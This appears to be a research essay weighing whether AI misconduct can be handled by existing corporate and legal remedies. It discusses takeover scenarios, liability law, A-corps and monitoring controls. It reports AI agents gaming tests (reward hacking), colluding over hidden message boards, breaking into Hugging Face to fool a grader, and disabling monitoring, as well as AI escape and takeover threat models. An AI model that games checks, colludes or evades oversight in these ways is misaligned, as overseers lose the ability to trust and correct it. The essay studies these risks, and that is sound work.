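A defender of the continuity view would find much of this familiar from the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century, when men like John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie made vast fortunes in American oil and steel and had great influence over politics. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that wealth at the top is now far more concentrated than it was then, and that this will make AI's effects worse. He thinks AI would probably have done limited damage if it had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and the government enforced competition law.

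Mukunda compares the richest individuals instead. Rockefeller's fortune at its peak in 1913 was about as large relative to the American economy as Musk's $1.11 trillion was in June 2026. Mukunda considers it new that so many people have effectively limitless money and can turn it into power so easily. Musk spent about $291 million on the 2024 elections, more than twice what all the campaigns raised in that year's most expensive Senate race. That was less than 0.03% of his 2026 fortune, the same proportion a family with $100,000 would spend by giving a candidate $26.

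Today's owners also entrench themselves in old ways that don't require AI. When SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, Elon Musk kept about 85% of the votes, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism that Adam Smith would hate*. Only a vote of the share class he controls can remove him, and he can leave those shares to his heirs through trusts. Ordinary shareholders gave up their rights to a jury trial and to sue as a group. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar hold over Meta.

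Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that AI also gives companies power over the rules. In earlier industrial eras, governments mostly kept control of competition policy, labour standards and financial regulation. Now a few companies supply the AI that hospitals, banks and ministries use, and their decisions about its design, price and availability can have the effect of public rules. But the article overstates the contrast with the past, since the East India Company made many of the rules in Bengal. If AI companies gain this kind of power in more countries and more areas of life, the difference is one of degree.

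The Gilded Age comparison is most useful for explaining who is likely to control AI and why governments may be slow to restrain them. It is a weaker guide to what they could do with AI, because the old industrialists relied on people even when they used force. In 1892 the steel manager Henry Clay Frick sent about 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton agency against striking workers at Homestead, Pennsylvania. The guards surrendered after a day of fighting, and Frick regained the steelworks only because the governor sent more than 8,000 militiamen. If Frick could have used robots instead of guards, he might not have needed the governor's help.

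The Gilded Age also ended. Congress passed a law against monopolies in 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, though his fortune then grew as his shares in the pieces rose. Reformers won elections partly with the votes of workers the industrialists depended on. Krugman leaves open the possibility that AI will provoke a similar reaction.

Even without a coup, voters could lose the ability to react. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America where elections continue and the candidate who promises the most material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else hears and believes. For years it might be hard to tell this society from a more comfortable Gilded Age. The difference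 would become clear if voters changed their minds and found they could no longer make the oligarchs do anything.

### Whose rule would be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human dictator with AI would be worse than an AI system that took power for itself. The argument starts with how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does when they can get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them far more closely than any parent watches a child. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

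However, neither the average person nor the average AI system is likely to seize power, so we have to compare those that would. That comparison can reverse the result. Suppose we could score how good each person's or AI system's values are for everybody else, with the average person at 0 and the average AI system at 10. We know less about the values of future AI systems, so their scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and only people and AI systems scoring below −20 would seize power. The numbers in the table are invented.

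| Who | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those below −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 10 | −24 |
| AI systems | 10 | 30 | −36 |
| People, if they vary as much as AI systems | 0 | 30 | −38 |

In the first two rows, AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power are worse than the people who do. The third row shows that this result depends on how much people vary. Davidson thinks people vary massively, and that someone who seizes power for a small group is likely to be self-obsessed and manipulative.

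Davidson also questions the cut-off. Whether someone seizes power may depend more on how willing they are to respect laws and other people's wishes than on how good their aims are. An AI system that wants everyone to flourish might take over because it is sure it could arrange this better than people could. The takeover would show that its developers had failed to make it accept human control, but they might still have given it decent aims. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to the quality of one's aims, the original averages would hold, and AI systems would be 10 points ahead.

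A human takeover could also be worse than an AI takeover because people can be sadistic or vengeful. A human ruler might torture enemies for pleasure, while an AI system with strange aims would have no reason to. Davidson adds that an AI system able to take over the world would probably be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

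On the other hand, Davidson points out that dictators often do terrible things to stay in power, so one whom nobody could remove might become less brutal. Hadshar considers the same argument but does not find it very convincing, because spite and fanaticism would remain. Her example of unchecked power is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

Davidson's larger worry is that future AI systems will spend most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, and relatively little on being kind. They might acquire a drive to make progress every minute, use resources efficiently and avoid anything the task does not require. A world run this way could contain very little that people value. This worry has become more serious since Davidson first published the essay in January 2025, when the evidence for AI's good character came largely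 from polite chatbots. Görgen reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

The essay discusses survival only briefly. Nearly any human ruler would want breathable air, food and probably some company, so some people would survive. An AI system needs none of these, so it could leave nobody alive even if it were less cruel than any dictator. People who care most about humanity's survival therefore have a strong reason to fear AI takeover more than human takeover, even if they accept everything Davidson says about sadism.

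Others doubt that the comparison matters much. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about Hadshar's work, reports the objection that a takeover by either humans or AI would lose most of the value of the future. It also reports that most takeovers would probably involve both human and AI power-seeking, so it would be hard to tell at the time which kind was happening.

An AI-enabled coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on Forethought's coup report pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the job and can't easily have people supervise it. A misaligned system could exploit this and keep the power for itself. If it handed the power over, that would be good evidence that it was aligned, but the person would get that evidence only after putting a country at risk.

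### Obedient to whom?

Alignment research could reduce the risk of AI takeover while making AI more useful to a would-be dictator. Hadshar notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI if they fear it will turn on them. Reliable AI would remove that fear. The 23% estimate describes the danger that would remain after developers had solved alignment in this sense.

Some invented numbers show how the trade-off could work. Suppose that AI takes over half the time if alignment fails and never if it succeeds, and that a few people seize control 5% of the time if alignment fails and 23% of the time if it succeeds. Improving the odds of alignment from 50% to 90% would cut the chance of AI takeover from 25% to 5%, but raise the chance of human takeover from 14% to about 21%. The combined risk would fall from 39% to about 26%, so the improvement would be worthwhile unless human takeover were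 nearly three times as bad as AI takeover.

In *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that misalignment and misuse are both severe dangers, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they don't think this trade-off is unavoidable. Making a model follow its operator's instructions more faithfully also helps malicious operators, but some techniques, such as making it refuse to help with a coup, need not. Hadshar gives the example of auditing models for hidden aims, which could expose a plot by the developers as well as a misaligned system.

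The number of AI developers involves a similar trade-off. A single developer would have no rivals to race against and could take more time over safety, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Cotra considers the opposite approach of keeping several companies level with one another, and points out that a tighter race would leave each less time to make its AI safe.

Some people would rather avoid choosing between human and AI rulers. In December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies have no good plan for superintelligence that doesn't end with AI in charge. Mowshowitz found the proposed alternatives worse or too unstable to last, and concluded that the only better plan was not to build it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but this still leaves open whom the monitors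 obey.

Cotra's answer, that AI systems should obey the law, works well against a chief executive, who cannot change the law, but less well against a head of government who can. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against the act. AI systems trained to obey whatever laws were in force could have served Hitler from then on. To prevent this, developers would have to train them to refuse some lawful orders as well, and somebody would have to decide which ones. The more such orders a system refuses, the more its developers have to rely on its judgement instead of their own control.

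## Do the remedies for companies and governments work on AI?

An AI company can lose a lawsuit and its executives can go to prison, but an AI system usually owns nothing and has no body to lock up. The result of the failed-remedy test therefore depends partly on whether a remedy has to restrain the developer or the system. The threat of punishment might prevent a takeover that would begin with a developer's carelessness. But if a system could escape even a careful developer, somebody would have to stop the system itself.

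### What each remedy relies on

Fines and damages work only if a company has the assets to pay them. A big developer has plenty, but not enough to pay for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. And after a successful takeover, no court could make the company pay anything.

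Criminal law can deter executives because they fear prison and their company can't serve the sentence for them. But prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person knew or intended. In the Volkswagen case, the German convictions of May 2025 came almost ten years after the scandal broke. Proving knowledge or intent will be harder if nobody told the AI system to do what it did. A developer could threaten to delete the system, but this would deter it only if it had an aim that deletion would block, and copies might survive elsewhere.

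Audits rely on evidence that the audited party can't fake. An accountant can compare a company's books with its bank's records. An AI system might behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, and nobody can yet reliably determine a system's aims by examining its internal workings. Whistleblower protection relies on staff who know a secret and are willing to reveal it. AI developers have such staff now, but may have fewer as AI takes over their work.

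Competition law relies on rivals. It can stop one developer from buying the others, but a thousand firms using copies of one model may not check one another much. The separation of powers relies on officials resisting one another. James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". If judges, ministers and legislators all took advice from the same AI system, they might still have opposing ambitions, but the system could mislead them all at once.

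| Remedy | What it relies on | Does it reach the developer? | Does it reach the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and fines | Assets, and a court able to seize them | Yes, up to what the company owns | No, unless the law lets the system hold assets |
| Criminal law for managers | People who fear prison | Yes, if prosecutors can prove what a manager knew | No |
| Audits | Evidence that nobody can fake; little change between inspections | Yes | Partly: outsiders can test it, but it may behave differently during tests |
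| Whistleblower protection | Staff who know and will talk | Yes, while people still do the work | Partly: another AI system could report it, if the two don't share an aim |
| Competition law | Rivals with different interests | Yes | Only if rival systems really differ |
| Separation of powers | Officials who resist one another, and time to do so | Partly: different authorities can check it, but all of them may depend on its AI | Partly: people can divide up its permissions, as long as they control them |

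### Laws aimed at the developer

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and all three put the duties on developers. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. They must also give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

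New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law signed in July 2026 follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both take effect in January 2027, and New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor to check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

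These laws cover more than ordinary corporate misconduct. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Illinois requires developers to plan for risks from models they use only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). That matters because a takeover or coup could begin with a model the developer never released.

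The penalties are small, though. A company with $500 million in revenue earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. SB 53 originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million. A California State Assembly analysis lists the reduction among several amendments, including one that limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The narrower definition may do more harm than the lower fine, because near misses give warning while there is still time to act.

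The Illinois audits share weaknesses with financial audits. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the energy company Enron did. Enron paid its auditor $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. The audits are also a year apart, which is a long time for a company that changes as quickly as Anthropic did in 2026.

### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older, more general laws over the break-in at Hugging Face. He called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described the break-in as a "warning shot" and as evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

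California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta says that AI developers are responsible for working safely "like any business". He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that puts growth before safety. His position is close to the continuity view. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

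Both accounts could be right. If a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger escapes, the zoo is to blame, and a lawsuit may persuade it to lock the gate. But the lawsuit won't tame the tiger, and it won't help much if nobody knows how to build a fence that holds. OpenAI implies roughly this when it says its competitors have the same problem.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one violation for every Californian who had seen a misleading statement about safety, and ten million had, each would owe $25 billion. The state also wants OpenAI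 to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The most useful remedy would probably be a court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. But according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A judge can order a company to monitor its agents, but even if the company sincerely tries, neither can guarantee that the monitoring will work.

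California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is fast compared with the Volkswagen case, where the company left regulators uncertain for more than a year before it admitted anything. But no court has yet ruled on California's claims, and the federal government's case against the cigarette companies took seven years to reach a judgment. Correction need not take that long, because a judge can order some changes before a trial ends, but we can infer little about how long it will take from how quickly California sued.

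Florida's Attorney General is also seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a complaint about harm to ChatGPT's users. ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026) reports that the suit followed a separate criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a role in a mass shooting. If courts accept such claims, AI executives will risk their own money as well as their company's.

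### Someone who acts for you

Developers have what economists call a principal–agent problem with their AI. An agent acts for a principal but knows more than the principal does and wants something else. When a driver takes her car to a garage, for example, she is the principal and the mechanic is her agent. He knows more than she does about what is wrong with the car, and if the garage pays him for each completed repair, he has a reason to report faults that aren't there.

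The 2026 paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies this to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. It points out that some terms AI researchers have coined for such behaviour already have equivalents in economics.

In economics, an agency rent is what an agent gains from the principal's ignorance. If an honest repair costs $300 and the mechanic gets away with charging $400, his rent is $100. Rents like this are annoying but rarely disastrous. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson therefore objected to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems keep gaining influence until people can no longer recover from a failure. Hanson said this fear didn't fit the large economic literature on how agents fail their principals.

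Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can stop AI systems from abusing their position. Most economic models assume that a court will enforce any contract, so we can't use them to predict what happens when the agent is stronger than the court.

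Christiano's scenario could happen with agency rents of ordinary size. AI systems could accumulate them and later use the resulting influence against people. Economists measure how much an agent takes from the principal, but not what the agent does with it. If a bodyguard overcharges his employer by $100 and spends the money on poison to kill him, the agency rent is still $100.

The models are even less useful for assessing the risk of a sudden disaster. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. But people who fear very capable AI mostly fear that it will do something its developers never thought of, and a model that rules this out by assumption can't show that the fear is unfounded. Economists have also written very little about principals who are less capable than their agents.

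The literature neither supports the fear of AI takeover nor counts much against it. It may be more useful for estimating how much influence AI agents will gain from ordinary work. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when agents compete. AI could raise or lower rents, because its work may be very hard to check but developers can easily make more copies to compete for that work. Economists would have to build new models to find out which effect is larger, and the results of such models can change completely with small changes in the assumptions.

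### What a contract leaves out

A contract that specified what the agent receives for every action in every situation would prevent the principal–agent problem, but nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that developers face the same difficulty when they choose rewards for training AI. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle and hit targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think developers should expect mistakes like this, however good their engineering is.

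Contracts between people work fairly well even though they are incomplete. Suppose a worker earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around one in her way because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom in effect add the missing clause to her contract, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

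Much of what restrains people lies outside any contract and takes effect long before anyone goes to court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* concedes that outside penalties "seem difficult to transpose" to AI. It proposes instead building in something like guilt, so that an AI system registers a loss whenever it predicts that people would condemn an action.

The vase example is now dated, because today's leading models have learned from so much human writing that they could easily explain why the worker should walk around it. But they may not act on this knowledge if their training rewarded something else. Economists know a similar problem. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative teaching, so a fixed salary can work better. AI developers, by contrast, train agents heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

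### A company run by AI

If nobody can write the perfect contract or be sure of instilling guilt, the law could give AI agents something to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose this in *How to Count AIs*, but they first point out that a court has to know which agent to punish. They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because one of the systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say how many there were.

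One possible legal remedy is to trace every AI action to a responsible person. Arbel and colleagues support this but think it isn't enough, because the person often couldn't have foreseen or prevented what the agent did. When a shop worker attacks a customer, courts punish the worker as well as the shop. To do the same with AI, courts would have to group together agents that share a goal, because punishing one agent won't deter another that doesn't care what happens to the first.

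Arbel and colleagues propose solving both problems with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and appear in court. The agent in charge would have a digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. A public register would name the human owner, and the law would treat anything an agent did with the key as the A-corp's own act. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to work through A-corps.

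If an A-corp committed fraud, a court could seize its money, including what it needs to rent computers. That would make it harder for its agents to achieve their goal, whatever it was, so they would have a reason to obey the law and to keep the key away from agents with different goals. A-corps that gave the key to the wrong agents would tend to go bankrupt. Under the proposal, the court wouldn't need to know what the agents wanted or how many there were.

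The proposal assumes that AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues support this with an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives. Such a demonstration can show that a model responds to a penalty described to it, but not that the model has an aim that lasts long enough for next year's fine to matter.

An A-corp would also need to own a lot before a court could deter it. Suppose a fraud brings in $1,000, courts catch one fraud in ten, and an A-corp that gets caught loses the proceeds and everything else it owns. The fraud then loses money on average only if the A-corp owns more than $9,000, because a 10% chance of losing $9,000 cancels out a 90% chance of gaining $1,000. For a $1 million fraud, it would have to own more than $9 million.

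The obvious objection is that A-corps would put resources in the hands of AI systems that might be waiting for a chance to seize power. This is harder to answer because a court would have more leverage over them only if they had more resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that capable systems with bad aims would look for resources anyway, and that without A-corps they would do so where courts couldn't see them. Agents that can prosper legally have less to gain from crime. A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop any A-corp that threatened that trade.

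These replies are fairly convincing about fraud but not about a takeover. An agent that expected to win would not worry about confiscation, because no court could confiscate anything afterwards. If most A-corps ran on copies of one model, they might also join the rebel instead of stopping it. Some agents would not need an A-corp's money either. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press, and agents might steal computing power the same way.

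Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the human owner could take an A-corp's money for herself, which would leave its agents with little to protect. They suggest she might do better by letting the agents spend some of it on their own goals. She would then be funding goals she may not share or even know about.

A-corps could also come to own much of the economy without breaking any law. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax them and that people would still be able to vote. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will care less about voters once they no longer need them, and tax revenue from A-corps would make that more likely.

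Others want to keep AI out of company law. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. Microsoft's September 2026 guidelines say AI models should not have legal personhood, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*.

### Trusting the model less

Companies have ways besides the threat of punishment to deal with people they can't fully trust. A bank limits how much each cashier can pay out and requires a second signature for large sums. Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, so that whoever fills in can discover any fraud.

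In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a similar approach, treating AI models as insider risks. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists his seven principles. For example, a separate model or another independent check should verify any high-impact action, and every meaningful action should leave a record that the model can't alter. The company should control the model's permissions from outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a transaction but can't carry it out.

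These controls transfer to AI much better than punishment does, because they don't require the model to fear anything and they work against honest mistakes as well as bad aims. A company could copy the banks' compulsory holidays by giving an agent's work to another developer's model for two weeks. The controls are good evidence for the continuity view's claim that the same remedies will work, but only for remedies that limit what someone can do.

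Limits on access still depend on people who can enforce them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* borrows from economics the distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the ability to make it in practice. Someone with an off switch has formal authority over an AI system. She has real authority only if she knows when to use it, and a system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to keep her uninformed. A company that had handed its payroll, stock control and customer service to one agent might also be unable to leave it switched off for long.

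Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice. Microsoft sells the infrastructure that would surround other developers' models, so it gains if customers trust that infrastructure instead of the model. His principles are also voluntary, and many companies may skip the controls unless the law requires them, because the controls slow them down.

A law requiring companies to limit their AI agents' permissions could work, because companies have assets to seize and managers who fear prison. It would have to be in force before an agent escaped, since a company can't limit the permissions of an agent that no longer runs on its computers.

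## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

If California wins its case against OpenAI, the result would be little help in choosing between the two views, because both can explain it. A defender of the continuity view can say that the law restrained an AI company like any other, while a defender of the distinctness view can reply that the court restrained the company and not its AI agents. We need to work out where the two views' predictions differ.

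| | If the continuity view is right | If the distinctness view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from AI misconduct | Mostly the people who own or use the AI | Sometimes no human at all |
| How misconduct spreads | Much as it does among people | Systems with different owners also coordinate with one another |
| Staff | Powerful organisations still need many willing people | Some organisations gain power while their staff shrink |
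| Correction | Known remedies work about as fast as before | Correction takes longer and longer, or fails |

The distinctness view predicts that agents will keep working, past obstacles, towards something no person wanted. A factory explosion would not confirm this, even though it benefits nobody, because it is an accident. If two airlines' pricing agents secretly agreed to raise fares, that would not confirm it either, because both airlines would profit, as cartel members usually do. The agents cooperating at the airlines' expense would be far more surprising.

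### Why most incidents settle little

Suppose someone who gives the two views even odds hears that an AI agent has cheated on a test. People cheat on tests too, so this news might have a probability of 0.6 if the distinctness view is true and 0.4 if the continuity view is true. Out of 200 possible futures, 100 for each view, the news would then arrive in 60 of the distinctness futures and 40 of the continuity futures. The distinctness view is true in 60 of the 100 futures where the news arrives, so the person's belief in it should rise from 50% to 60%.

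Suppose the news is instead that agents with different owners have cooperated against those owners, and that this has a probability of 0.5 on the distinctness view and 0.05 on the continuity view. It happens in 50 of the distinctness futures and only 5 of the others. Belief in the distinctness view should then rise to 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. In general,

new belief = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

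where *p* is the earlier belief in a view, *a* is the probability of the event if that view is true, and *b* is its probability if the other view is true.

The cooperation was slightly less likely than the cheating under the distinctness view (0.5 compared with 0.6), but it is much better evidence because the continuity view almost ruled it out. Most news about AI misbehaviour is more like the cheating. It may be alarming, but companies and their employees have done similar things.

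Weak evidence can add up. If ten independent events each had a probability of 0.6 under the distinctness view and 0.4 under the other view, seeing all ten would raise belief in the distinctness view from 50% to 98%. But if all ten involved copies of one model with the same fault, they would be little more evidence than a single event. The absence of an event is also evidence. If nobody sees agents cooperate against their owners, belief in the distinctness view should fall from 50% to about 34%.

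### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. The test accidentally included some impossible tasks, and agents stuck on these started looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

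The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Within about four hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had never set up. They broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

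METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% still joined in. They thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least one agent refused, calling another agent's conduct malicious in a passage quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

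No human benefited from the incident. OpenAI's test was spoiled and the company was sued, and Hugging Face suffered a break-in. This favours the distinctness view's prediction about who gains.

A defender of the continuity view could point out that employees also cheat at their employer's expense. In 2016 American regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because its staff had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Much like OpenAI's agents, the staff had targets they couldn't meet honestly. The bank earned far less from the accounts than it paid in fines. But its employees could earn bonuses from the fake accounts before the bank dismissed about 5,300 of them, whereas nobody gained from the agents' cheating. Someone who started at even odds, and gave such an incident a probability of 60% on the distinctness view and 30% on the continuity view, would end up 67%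 confident in the distinctness view.

Both models involved in the incident belonged to OpenAI, so it doesn't show models with different owners coordinating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt.

The evidence on correction is mixed. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a correction lag of two days compared with Volkswagen's seven years. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Luck may also have helped, since many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't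 know why. Greenblatt adds that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The lag was over two months if counted from May.

The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. A LessWrong reader objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

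One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it had surprised them. A surprise should change an expert's mind about something, but that might be how capable agents are or how carelessly companies test them. The incident favours the distinctness view only if it was more likely under that view than under the continuity view.

### Cheating advisers and cheating agents

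Misconduct spreads among people too. In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), the economists Dimmock, Gerken and Graham measured how much by studying mergers between American firms of financial advisers, because advisers don't choose the colleagues a merger brings them. Dishonest advisers may otherwise choose to work together, so finding several in one office doesn't show that any of them corrupted the others.

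Dimmock and colleagues illustrate the method in a 2015 version of the paper. In their example, one firm buys another, and both have offices in Boston and Chicago. Only the buyer's Boston office has a history of fraud. After the merger, the acquired firm's Boston advisers work beside people who have committed fraud, while its Chicago advisers work beside people who haven't. If the Boston group then commits more fraud than the Chicago group, the new colleagues are the likely cause.

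Dimmock and Gerken (2018) report in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a merger brought them a colleague with a record of it. In the paper's 2015 version, only 1.14% of advisers at the merging firms committed fraud in a three-year period. A 37% increase would raise that to about 1.56%, or roughly four more advisers in every thousand.

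In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its work was faulty, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could stay honest by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

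Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but the other OpenAI models tested and two small models from other developers also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

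This partly supports the continuity view. Vaid draws on psychological research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval, and the agents did the same. Some wrote in their reasoning that earlier acceptance made the approach look permissible. In another experiment, Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated without seeing anyone else do it.

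However, the effect was far larger on the agents than on the financial advisers. The figures are not directly comparable, for several reasons. The agents could see a working cheat for the problem they were stuck on, whereas many advisers may never have learned how a colleague committed fraud. The agents also risked nothing by cheating, while an adviser who cheats may lose a career. Finally, the adviser figures cover three years of varied work, but the agents had one short task that they could not pass honestly.

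Misconduct may also spread more easily among copies of one AI model than among people, because the copies are far more alike. Dimmock and colleagues found that misconduct spread more strongly between advisers of similar ages or the same ethnicity. This would be a difference of degree, but it could have a threshold. Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct by an adviser leads to 0.59 more. At that rate, 100 cases would lead to 59, then about 35, then 21, and the spread would eventually stop. If each case led to more than one other, misconduct would keep spreading until there was nobody left to corrupt.

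In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one persistent cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating grows may depend heavily on the task. Bad behaviour among people can also grow this way, as in bank runs and riots, so crossing the threshold for such growth would not be unprecedented.

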